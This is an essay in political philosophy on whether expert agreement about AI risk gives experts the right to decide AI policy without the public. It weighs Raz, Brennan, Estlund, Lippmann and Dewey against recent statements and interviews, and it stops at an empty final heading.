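# Expert consensus and the public's say in decisions about AI risk

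## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) may cause harms ranging from the loss of a job to, in the view of some researchers, the extinction of humanity. People disagree about how large these risks are and who should decide how to handle them. Members of the public who ask for a part in those decisions sometimes hear that experts have already considered the matter. This reply moves from a claim about what experts know to a claim about who should decide, and that step needs an argument.

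On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers published "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 people had signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the accompanying release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and build institutions to steer it.

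In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore accepts everything in the statement except its list of actors. She objects that the statement mentions society only once, as a beneficiary rather than a participant. She proposes a worldwide public consultation and closes by asking who the "we" in the statement's title is.

Her complaint is only partly fair to the signatories. Policymakers are on the list, and in a democracy voters can remove many of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed, also called for "collective, democratic choices" in a separate statement, quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). UVA Darden (2026), the business school that announced Korinek's part in the project, presents the text as one contribution to an unsettled debate. So the signatories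 did not claim that experts should rule, but they left open whether the public has any role beyond electing policymakers, which is Landemore's question.

### Six steps

People who reply that experts have considered the matter rarely spell out the argument. The version below is reconstructed from parts that different people have argued for separately.

1. Experts have examined the question.
2. They agree on the answer.
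3. Their agreement is reliable: they would probably not agree if the answer were wrong.
4. The question is one that expertise can answer.
5. So other people should believe the experts' verdict.
6. So experts should decide what to do, and nobody needs to consult the public.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a scale for how democratic AI governance is, describes a closely related argument that it calls the technocratic critique. According to this critique, AI is complex and hard to understand, so a democratic process would give decisions to people who will make them badly. The critique is shorter than the six steps because it relies only on AI's complexity and doesn't require experts to agree with one another.

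"Experts have examined the question" doesn't specify who the experts are or what question they examined. An expert has specialised knowledge of a question, but it is far from obvious who has such knowledge of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (one that polls a panel in repeated rounds), counted 272 people as eligible. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, most had produced at least three substantive works, and 228 had done both. Of the 227 who gave a type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems of their time. About four in five of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe.

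One could draw the line elsewhere and count the people who build AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI researchers, gives a reason for caution about that: 63% of its respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same means, such as resources. Skill in building a system need not bring knowledge of how it might go wrong, much as a software developer need not be a security specialist. (It is possible to be too strict here. If only people who already take the safety literature seriously count as experts on AI safety, their agreement about its importance is not very surprising.)

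In this argument, expert consensus means agreement among most qualified people that a stated claim is true. It is easy to confuse with agreement on a policy. According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, the core of "We Must Act Now" is a set of claims about what AI "could" do, followed by a call to act. People could sign that whether they put the chance of an economic upheaval at 10% or 90%. Axios attributes the breadth of support, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague". The signatures are good evidence that many economists think a very large change is possible, but weak evidence about how probable it is and almost no evidence about which law a legislator should pass.

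The agreement's reliability depends on how the experts reached it. A hundred doctors who all learned a dosage from the same misprinted textbook provide about as much evidence as one of them. Structural engineers deserve more trust because bridges fall down when the calculations are wrong, and other engineers find out why. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

The argument also depends on the kind of question being decided. An engineer can work out how much traffic a bridge will bear, but not whether the bridge is worth the view it would spoil for a town. *Democratic AI is Possible* applies this distinction to AI. It concedes that laypeople should not make technical decisions, just as nobody wants a diagnosis from someone without medical training, but argues that many decisions about AI, from which data to collect to which goals to specify, depend heavily on values.

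### Belief and power

If the first four steps hold, it is hard to reject the fifth, that other people should believe the verdict. The sixth step concerns power rather than belief, and it needs further support.

The argument involves two kinds of authority. Epistemic authority is standing that gives others a reason to believe what one says. Practical authority is a right to make decisions that bind others. A doctor advising a patient normally has only the epistemic kind. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 90% chance of ending her back pain and a 2% chance of killing her. She may believe both figures and still refuse, because she would rather live with the pain than take that risk. She has made no mistake about surgery, and the surgeon's greater knowledge does not give him the right to operate anyway. A football referee, by contrast, has practical authority. The players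 have to comply with his ruling even when they and everyone else watching the replay can see that it was wrong.

Getting from "believe the experts" to "let the experts decide" requires another premise, such as "whoever knows most about a question should decide it". The patient is a counterexample to that as a general rule, but not to every narrower version of it. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient without asking, and health officials can confine the carrier of a dangerous disease against their will. A defender of expert decision can say that catastrophic AI risk (a chance of harm to a whole society or to humanity) is more like quarantine than back pain, because a bad choice endangers other people. This comparison seems to me to overlook only that the officials' power to quarantine comes from a law, and not simply from their knowledge of infection.

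 They also have to answer to others for how they use it.

The medical comparison is limited because the patient decides mainly for herself, whereas a decision about a very capable AI system affects everybody, and whatever the outcome, some people will live with a choice they would not have made. The comparison shows that knowing more does not by itself give someone the right to decide, but it leaves open who should decide instead. *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, an opinion piece in International Policy Digest, gives an example closer to AI, in that the decision affects many people. It says that public consultations help determine whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, even though the public does not understand how the manufacturer makes it.

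Legitimacy is what makes it rightful for a person or body to hold decision-making power over others. A neighbour with a degree in finance might manage a family's savings better than the family does, but he still needs their permission. Accountability is a separate requirement, which means having to explain decisions to a body that can ask questions and impose consequences. The treasurer of a sports club has both if the members elected him and can vote him out when the accounts look wrong.

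Neither is the same as trust. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) describes a "crisis of legitimacy" in the institutions that develop and govern AI, by which he largely means that Americans have lost confidence in them. He also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts over both government and industry to set limits on AI. A defender of expert decision-making could cite that result in support, since people may choose to delegate a decision to those they trust. But then the experts' right to decide would come from the public's choice to delegate, so someone would have to ask the public first.

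The sixth step also combines a claim about who decides with a claim about who is consulted, and either could hold without the other. Experts could make the final decision but be required to consult the public first, or elected politicians could decide without consulting either group. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) rejects a public vote on AI without relying on expert agreement. It argues that nobody sees the future clearly and that companies already learn from the market what people want. Showing that the six steps fail would not refute that argument.

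### The argument in use

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni appealed to expert opinion to calm fears of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. His MIT Technology Review article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, included the advice to ask "the people who should really know". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the AI researchers he surveyed replied, a response rate of 41%. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never.

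These answers are about timing, which is a different question from the one in the headline. A researcher could tick "more than 25 years" and still believe that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous once it came. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, and Etzioni apologised. According to a summary by FHI, the Oxford institute Dafoe was associated with, they criticised the survey's design and Etzioni's reading of it, and found his results similar to those of an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

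In an interview that NBC broadcast on 14 May 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said he would rather have the AI companies than the government define "reasonable boundaries". His reason, quoted in Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?*, was that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible". Hetzner (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* that Schmidt wanted an agreement among the "key players" to avoid a race to the bottom.

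Even if Schmidt was right about who understood the technology, knowing what is possible is not enough to decide which boundaries are reasonable. The companies he wanted to set those boundaries also had a financial interest in where they fell. The industry was not united behind his view, either. That month, Semafor contrasted it with that of Sundar Pichai, then Google's chief executive, who wanted governments to develop policy frameworks for AI.

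It would be unfair to present the remark as Schmidt's settled position. Later that month he called AI an "existential risk" and said that what to do about it was a broader question for society, according to Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023). That October he and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed an international panel of experts, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to inform governments about what AI can do. In 2026 he signed "We Must Act Now".

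The panel that Schmidt and Suleyman proposed would have had only epistemic authority. In his October 2023 polemic *AI hysteria is out of control*, Lewis still predicted that such a body would end debate and move decisions out of public view. He offers little evidence that the climate panel had that effect, but his underlying worry is reasonable. If politicians hear from only one body, and it presents one option as the only responsible one, that body can in effect settle a decision it has no right to make.

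Others appeal to experts to restrict AI. Late in 2026, after an executive at Meta warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to sound the alarm before Congress regulated the industry. She called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covers both appeals. Ansari and Sanders want people to believe the scientists and an elected legislature to act on that belief, so neither takes the sixth step. Their argument does need a judgement that a risk of this size justifies a ban or a pause, which Hinton's estimate does not include.

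### The decisions at stake

"How to handle AI risk" covers at least four decisions, and the case for leaving them to experts may be stronger for some than for others.

One question is whether to build a given system at all. On CBS's *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper said to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that nobody had voted for so large a change to society. According to Townhall, Amodei agreed, and when Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, he answered "no one".

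Another question is how much risk to accept. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes a podcast in which Tristan Harris, a longtime critic of the technology industry, says that six people are determining the future for eight billion without their consent. He adds that the leaders of the top laboratories privately put the chance of human extinction at 20% and are willing to take the bet. That figure is hearsay, too weak to rely on. But his complaint would still apply if the true chance were 1%, because somebody would have to decide whether the benefits were worth the risk, and the people exposed could still ask why they had no part in deciding.

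When to release a system is a further decision, because release exposes people who had no part in building it to its risks. The scale is unusual, with OpenAI reporting 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, a figure Landemore cites. Testers can measure how often a model gives dangerous help, but someone else may have to decide what rate is too high.

The last is when to pause, and on what terms to start again. In September 2026 Amodei argued for deliberately pacing the development of the most capable systems, and Altman and Elon Musk joined him in calling for stronger safeguards. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* recounts that Donald Trump rejected new limits as a gift to China, while Chinese officials described Amodei's proposal as an American attempt to hold their country back. Researchers could in principle tell all of them how much a six-month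 delay would improve safety, but that would not settle how much national advantage to give up for it.

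## The case for letting experts decide

Even if we should believe experts, it takes a further argument to show that their knowledge should give them power over us, and several philosophers have tried to supply one. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that one person can have authority over others when obeying that person helps them do what they already have reason to do. Jason Brennan, a political philosopher, starts from everyone's right not to live under incompetently made decisions. The more careful philosophers, including these two, do not claim that clever people deserve to rule. Neither Raz nor Brennan was writing about AI, but someone who wants experts to decide on AI risk can draw on both.

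### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He called his answer the service conception because it holds that an authority has to serve the people under it. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) describes it as the most influential theory of legitimate authority and sets out the conditions an authority must meet.

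The central condition is the normal justification thesis, which Raz put forward in 1986. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the thesis is that the normal way to show that a would-be authority, A, has authority over a person, B, is to show that B is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. These reasons are facts about what B ought to do, and B can be wrong about them. For example, someone who is impatient to try a new AI model may still have good reason to wait.

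Raz added that an authority should base its directives on reasons its subjects already have. For example, people have reason to pay a fair share towards the common good, and a tax office helps them by working out what that share is. He also held that a legitimate directive replaces its subjects' own weighing of the reasons, rather than just adding another reason to weigh.

Simple arithmetic supports following experts even when we disagree with them, though this can sound like a demand for blind obedience. Suppose a harbour pilot picks the safe channel nine times in ten, and a yacht's owner picks it seven times in ten. If the owner follows the pilot only when he agrees with her, he takes the channel he would have taken anyway and is still right only seven times in ten. To benefit from her skill, he has to follow her even when he thinks she is wrong.

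Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Most members don't care about inflatable toys, but they want the club to run well, and the board is better placed than any one of them to judge what that takes. Ideally, the board has already weighed the members' reasons, so they do best to follow the rule without weighing those reasons again.

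The members need not have agreed to any of this. Kirby explains that Raz gave consent only a marginal role, in which it can make an authority legitimate that would otherwise fall just short.

### A release decision under Raz's test

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Companies could use it to repair their systems, and criminals to break into them. A nurse whose hospital runs on old software has some reason to want the tools that such a model would bring to her ward, but a much stronger reason to want the hospital's computers to keep working.

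A team of testers with access to the model can estimate how much it would help an attacker, which the nurse can't do. Even if she could, she couldn't act on the estimate by herself, because her refusal to use the model wouldn't protect any hospital, whereas a ruling that every developer follows might. Raz thought the ability to secure this kind of coordination was a major factor in the legitimacy of political authorities, perhaps the main one. So when the question is whether the model is too dangerous to release this month, the nurse probably complies better with her own reasons if the testers' ruling binds everyone, including her.

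It matters who employs the testers, because testers who work for the developer may rule for reasons that the nurse does not share, such as next quarter's revenue. This concern applies even to a company that advertises its caution. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, reports Dario Amodei's admission that his company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. Raz allowed an authority to act on some concerns of its own, such as the needs of its bureaucracy, as long as it acts primarily for its subjects' reasons. A commercial motive therefore doesn't disqualify a developer outright, but somebody has to show that it did not determine the ruling.

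The nurse also has to be able to find this out. In his 2006 article, Raz wrote that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, meaning that an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would reveal it. A release that could shut down hospitals would call for much more inquiry than a yacht club's authority over inflatable toys, and that inquiry would fail if the developer kept its test results to itself. Kirby finds other passages in which Raz seems not to require that subjects believe in an authority's legitimacy, so a defender of experts could try to drop this condition. Kirby argues that this would mean giving up Raz's claim that people who obey an authority are still relying on their own judgement.

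Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objects that the thesis gives authority to the wrong people. A client may do better by following her financial adviser's instructions exactly, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she comply, and she doesn't have to answer to him if she ignores him. Raz could reply that the adviser is only giving conditional advice, since people are free not to pursue wealth. That reply works better for AI risk than for finance. Nobody is free to ignore a serious danger to other people, so a ruling about such a danger is more than conditional advice.

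### Where deciding for oneself counts more

Raz limited this argument with what he called the independence condition. An authority has no power over matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alf, for whom it would be better to choose his own friends even if a team of government psychologists could choose better ones.

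Some decisions about AI look like Alf's, such as whether to confide in a chatbot or let it help raise one's children. A panel of psychologists might get these right more often than parents do, but that would not entitle it to issue orders.

The release decision is harder to classify. The nurse might say that how much danger to accept in return for better tools is a decision about her own life. But she would also be deciding for every patient in the hospital, some of whom are more cautious than she is, and the value of running her own life does not obviously give her a say over theirs. On this reading, Raz's limit applies to personal choices and leaves decisions about catastrophic risk to whoever judges it best, so it is less of a problem for the defender of experts than it first seems.

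The limit can also be read more broadly. Anna Stilz argues that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities, because otherwise large parts of their lives come to seem hostile and beyond their control. If that interest counts as a form of deciding for oneself, the limit covers much of what governments and companies do about AI. Placani also argues that a person may have no common scale for comparing the value of a better decision with the value of having made it herself. If she can't compare them, she can't tell whether the authority is legitimate.

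Under Raz's test, model testers have a strong claim to be obeyed when they find that a model is dangerous, but a weaker claim to decide how much danger is worth accepting. Raz expected such uneven results. On his account, an authority can be legitimate for some people on some subjects but not others, and he doubted that any state has all the authority it claims. Scott Hershovitz goes further in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, arguing that Raz's thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

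### A right to competent decisions

Brennan (2011) argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that a man who learns that the jurors ignored the evidence when they convicted him has no duty to accept the verdict, even if he committed the crime. A government that knows how the jury reached the verdict would also wrong him by enforcing it. Brennan compares the jury to a physician who asks a witchdoctor to choose a drug by reading the letters in a bowl of alphabet soup. Even if the soup spells out the right medicine, the patient has a complaint because the physician exposed him to undue risk.

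Brennan derives what he calls the competence principle from cases like these. Under this principle, it is unjust to use force or threats of force to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or to alter their prospects significantly, as a result of a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. The same applies when a generally competent body makes the decision in an incompetent and unreasonable way. A jury's careful work in many other cases does not justify imposing a verdict it reached incompetently on this defendant.

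Brennan then applies the principle to governments, whose decisions are also momentous and hard to escape, and finally to the voters who choose them. A single vote is so unlikely to change a result that voters have little incentive to inform themselves. His remedy is a moderate form of epistocracy, the rule of those who know more. Elections and parliaments would work much as they do now, but only citizens who had shown enough competence could vote, perhaps by passing an exam. He points out that all democracies already exclude children for lack of competence, and that the United States does not let just anyone run the Federal Reserve, its central bank.

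He concedes that reasonable people would disagree about where to draw the line between competent and incompetent voters, and that this makes epistocracy somewhat unjust. But he claims that it is less unjust than letting everyone vote and would probably produce better results, though "we do not know for sure".

David Estlund's best-known objection to epistocracy is that knowing better does not make anyone the boss. Brennan answers that he never said it did. What he calls his anti-authority tenet holds that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others, not that expertise is a reason to grant it. He repeated the point in a comment on an Econlib blog post (2011), writing that the tenet "undermines" power and does not justify it. This answers Estlund's objection, but it also means that the tenet is no reason to give experts power. It could disqualify a legislature from ruling on AI,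 but a laboratory would need some other justification for ruling in its place.

A defender of experts could still make good use of Brennan's argument. In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about a Tennessee bill that would make it an offence to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support in open-ended conversations. Amodei called the bill "dumb" and thought the people who wrote it probably had little idea what AI models could do. If he was right about them, and if the state enforced such a law, people who had found comfort in a chatbot would have a complaint much like the defendant's. Amodei was fairly relaxed about the bill, because the great majority of such bills never pass and officials often interpret bad laws mildly. Brennan's exam would do little about this case, because it would screen voters and the bill was written by legislators.

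Brennan's reason for the competence principle is that people have a right not to bear undue risk from careless decisions. That reason applies to companies as well as parliaments, although the principle, taken literally, covers only decisions backed by force. A company that releases a model does not back that decision with force. Still, a developer that relies on the principle has to accept that each of its own decisions must meet the same standard.

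### Lippmann, Dewey and the limits of attention

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had worked on propaganda in the First World War, had a less insulting argument. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), he argued that modern life had become too complicated for citizens to govern in the way democratic theory expected. He included himself, writing "I cannot find time to do what is expected of me", by which he meant knowing what was going on and having an opinion worth expressing on every public question. He thought policy was better left to trained administrators. In his view, the public had an interest in there being rules and could support or oppose the people who enforced them, but it could not usefully judge the content of the rules.

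This argument applies even to intelligent people. A virologist is an ordinary member of the public when the subject is interest rates. A citizen who wanted an informed view on AI risk would need to follow safety testing, computer security and chip exports, on top of schools, taxes and a job. Lippmann could fairly doubt that she would have the time.

The American philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted that most people can't carry out technical investigations, but argued that they only need to be able to judge how other people's findings bear on their common concerns. Experts also depend on the public to tell them what it needs, just as a shoemaker who knows best how to mend a shoe depends on the wearer to say where it pinches. Dewey argued that a government of experts that the masses cannot inform will end up serving the few.

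In August 2023 several AI developers let visitors to DEF CON, a large computer security conference, hunt for failures in their language models. In February 2024 organisers in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, ran a similar event to explore how AI systems work in key areas of Black life. Participants could find problems that a company's own staff would not have thought to look for, but the companies still decided what to fix.

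Dewey's reply is strongest for harms that people are already living with, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager's eating disorder or a benefits office that trusts a faulty model. It is weaker for catastrophes such as an attack with a pathogen designed by an AI system, because nobody has lived through one and the public has no experience to report. The experts have none either, so they must rely on models and arguments, and Lippmann's point about time still applies to those. But Dewey does show that experts who never ask the public will get some of the facts wrong, so even a convinced technocrat has a reason to consult it.

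### Appointed experts and self-appointed ones

Democracies already hand important decisions to experts, which is probably the most persuasive evidence for letting experts decide. But the details of how democracies do this matter.

A committee at the Bank of England sets British interest rates under an act of Parliament passed in 1998, and the Treasury sets the committee's inflation target. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can also give the Bank directions on monetary policy, subject to Parliament's approval, and Parliament could repeal the act. One reason for such arrangements is that politicians are tempted to cut rates too soon when an election is coming. Raz wrote that he might do well to follow someone else because of his own bias and "the weakness of my resolve", and legislators can recognise the same faults in themselves.

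In the United States, companies may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The drug's developer usually runs and pays for the trials, but the FDA decides whether the results are good enough. Congress sets the rules for approval and has changed them more than once. In 1962 it began to require evidence that a drug works, in addition to evidence that it is safe, and in 2018 it let some patients with life-threatening illnesses try drugs that the FDA had not approved. Amodei told Patel that he wants further reform because he expects AI to produce more new drugs than the approval process can handle. He may be right that the FDA is too slow, and if so, he can make that case to Congress.

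Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator delegates part of its job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new aircraft of that type. Congress tightened the law on certification in 2020. These corrections came late, but it was already clear in law who had the authority to make them.

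In all these cases an elected body chose the task and gave it to experts it could later overrule. The cases are strong support for a comparable expert body on AI, but weak support for relying on the developers' own experts, since no legislature has given them the task. If anything, the drug regulator is a precedent against relying on them, because it exists because Congress did not want drug companies to judge their own products.

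Self-appointed experts do have a defence, because Raz's test does not require an authority to be appointed. When a passing doctor takes charge at a road accident, the bystanders should do as she says, and it would be absurd to ask who elected her. A developer could say that it is in the same position because it understands the danger, nobody else is ready, and somebody has to act. But the comparison holds only briefly, since the doctor's authority ends when the ambulance comes. She also did not cause the crash and isn't selling anything to the victims. Nathan Adams's proposed amendment to Raz's theory would also require an authority to be sufficiently trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with its power. A developer might meet both requirements, but it can't credibly certify this itself.

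Nor is public silence a form of appointment. The philosopher Lea Brilmayer has a good example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. If the chairman of a board proposes a date for the next meeting and nobody objects, the board has agreed. If a window washer swings in and proposes the same date to the same silence, it has agreed to nothing. (Developers also say that they answer to their customers, which is a different claim, about accountability in the market.)

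Amodei does not defend self-appointment. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, including himself, being in charge of the technology's future. In June 2026 he proposed giving the government the legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call this an attempt to lock in his company's lead. Whatever his motives, his proposal is much closer to FDA regulation than to letting experts appoint themselves.

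### The argument from speed

In the same February interview, Patel asked Amodei who should set the principles in Claude's "constitution", the document that describes how Anthropic wants its AI model to behave. Amodei suggested that the company could revise it, that rival companies could publish their own for comparison, and that wider society could contribute. He mentioned an earlier experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, polled people on what such a document should contain. He said representative governments could also have a part, but added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow."

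The remark was directly about a company document, though people have quoted it as a dismissal of legislation in general. He did add that this was why people should be careful about regulating AI, but elsewhere in the conversation he asked for more law. He opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, calling ten years an eternity at the current pace. He wanted rules on transparency first. If the danger of AI-assisted bioterrorism became clear, which he thought might happen later that year, he could imagine a law being passed quickly to force companies to install filters against it.

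One argument for letting experts decide is speed. A bill can take two years to pass, and by then the models it describes may be out of date. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes parliaments and regulators as struggling to keep up with technologies that advance faster than the law. If a system turns out to have a dangerous capability, someone has to decide that same day whether to switch it off, and only the people working on it understand it well enough to make that decision.

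The usual reply is that legislators can agree on a procedure before the emergency. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%. The exchanges and their regulator settled this rule beforehand, so nobody debates it while prices are falling. In the same way, a law could empower a testing body to block a release for sixty days when a model crosses a stated threshold, and require the body to explain its decision to a committee of legislators within two weeks. Experts would still make the decision in the emergency, but they would be using a power that legislators had given them.

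Amodei raised a similar idea when he told Patel that, in principle, a law could require every AI constitution to begin with the same special section, which would override whatever a company wrote after it. He rejected the idea as too rigid, which is a fair worry about any rule that tries to foresee particular dangers. The worry applies less to a rule about who may act, for how long and who reviews the decision afterwards, because such a rule can cover dangers that nobody foresaw. Some cases may still fit no procedure, and then the experts on the spot will have to act first and answer for it later. Quick ways of consulting the public might help in cases between those extremes.

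Speed is also a problem for experts. Amodei told Patel he worried that one of the most consequential decisions of all would reach him as half a page of notes, with two minutes to choose between A and B, and that he would pick B because he had to eat lunch. A decision made that way would fail Brennan's principle just as the inattentive jury does, however much the person making it knew about AI.

The argument is somewhat circular when a developer makes it, because developers help set the pace. A critic at the newsletter Obsolete accuses Amodei of treating democratic government as a "nice-to-have" on a timescale of years while he builds something he thinks could arrive next year. The critic quotes Amodei's statement that joint oversight by elected governments "would be the work of years", and argues that a democratic process would have to begin with whether to build the technology at all. The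 criticism is a little harsh, since Amodei has also campaigned for the industry to slow down. But if developers can slow down, as he argued in September 2026, then the shortage of time is partly a choice and a weaker reason for leaving legislators out.

### The argument from secrecy

Some facts about AI are dangerous to publish. If testers find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious, publishing the prompt would give it to anyone who wanted it. Security researchers have the same problem with ordinary software, so they commonly give the maker of a faulty program time to fix it, often ninety days, before they describe the fault publicly. A citizens' hearing cannot examine such things openly, because an attacker could be watching. People who favor leaving these decisions to experts conclude that only those with clearance can make them.

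Secrecy is a reason to let only experts see the exact prompts that get dangerous help out of an AI model, but not a reason to let only experts decide policy. People can have a sensible view on whether a company should sell a model that would help a beginner make a biological weapon, even if they don't know how to get that help from it. In 1963 the United States Senate voted 80 to 19 for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Senators and newspapers had argued about it for weeks. The warhead designs stayed secret throughout, but the aims and most of the risks could be debated openly.

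Details and aims are not always easy to separate. To choose a sensible threshold for blocking a release, the public would need some idea of how close current models are to it, but a precise answer might help people who would misuse it. One way round this is to let a few outsiders see everything and report in general terms, as legislators on intelligence committees do. These outsiders will miss things, and the public has to take much of what they say on trust, but they don't work for the organisation they are checking.

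That independence matters because a company may withhold a test result to avoid helping an attacker or to avoid looking bad a week before a launch, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Someone other than the company therefore needs to decide what stays secret.

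## The democratic objection to expert rule

Even if the experts on AI risk are honest, agree with one another and are right, that alone does not give them the authority to decide for everybody. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls the assumption that knowledge is enough the "expert/boss fallacy."

Brennan's paper, *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, lists three claims that the American philosopher David Estlund finds in most defences of epistocracy: that some political questions have correct answers, that some people know more of those answers than others, and that their knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of his argument, many democrats deny the first claim and treat political answers as a matter of personal preference, while others deny the second. Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects only the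 third. His position suits AI well, because someone who has tested models for ten years clearly knows things a senator doesn't.

Daniel Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Authority and Expertise*. He thinks the only plausible argument for an expert's authority is that it makes up for some failing in the person who obeys, such as unreliable judgement. If so, the expert has authority only if obeying doesn't bring back much the same problem. Someone who distrusts her own views on AI because she owns shares in an AI company gains little by obeying a panel whose members own shares too.

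### Why people can reject any list of experts

Estlund's own argument requires political power to have a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. A point of view can qualify even if it is mistaken, but not if it is crazy or vicious, so the justification doesn't have to satisfy a racist who wants to rule over other races. In Estlund's example, even if the pope does communicate directly with God, atheists are neither crazy nor vicious to doubt it, so the state may not coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

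A person can therefore believe that some people understand AI risk far better than she does and still reject every proposed list of those people. She can doubt that engineers know enough about danger, or that safety researchers approached the subject with an open mind. Even if she is wrong on both counts, neither doubt is unreasonable, and under Estlund's condition that is enough to defeat a claim to rule based on the list.

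An exam would not settle the matter. Brennan, who accepts Estlund's condition, describes a voter, Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister favours one of them. Sally may well vote competently, but she would fail the exam. He also imagines an election between a candidate who would help the economy but undermine civil liberties and one who would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. A voter who thinks civil liberties decide the matter could reasonably object to an exam that fails her for not knowing economics. An exam for AI experts would raise the same kind of dispute over how much computer science, biology or economics to include.

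Estlund leaves it largely open which points of view qualify, which is a weakness in his argument. He rules out Nazis and lets in atheists, but it is unclear whether someone who thinks that all talk of AI risk is marketing would qualify. People also have doubts about democracy, which raises the question of why it passes a test that epistocracy fails. He replies that equal citizenship doesn't require anyone to accept that somebody else is wiser. He calls it a conjecture that no undemocratic arrangement could win the agreement of all qualified points of view as a better way to achieve justice.

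Estlund thinks that a democratic decision has authority because all qualified points of view can accept the procedure and because the procedure does better than chance. Fairness alone would not be enough. A coin toss is perfectly fair, since everyone has equally little influence over the result, but hardly anyone would want to choose an AI policy that way. His model is the jury. A jailer must not free a prisoner because he privately disagrees with the verdict, even if he is right, but he would have no such duty to respect a verdict reached by dice. In the same way, a legislature's decision about AI can bind people even when the experts would have made a better one. Estlund says that this authority has limits but doesn't say where they lie, which is a problem when a mistake might be catastrophic.

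Estlund declines to claim more accuracy for voters than this on the basis of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785, since people who share a prejudice can easily do worse than chance. According to the theorem, if each voter is somewhat more likely than not to choose correctly between two options, and they err independently, a majority vote in a large group is much more likely to be correct than any one voter. Estlund writes that 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time are almost certain to get the answer right by majority rule, but the chance is only about 73%, and it takes around 10,000 people to reach 98%.

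### Knowledge and hidden bias

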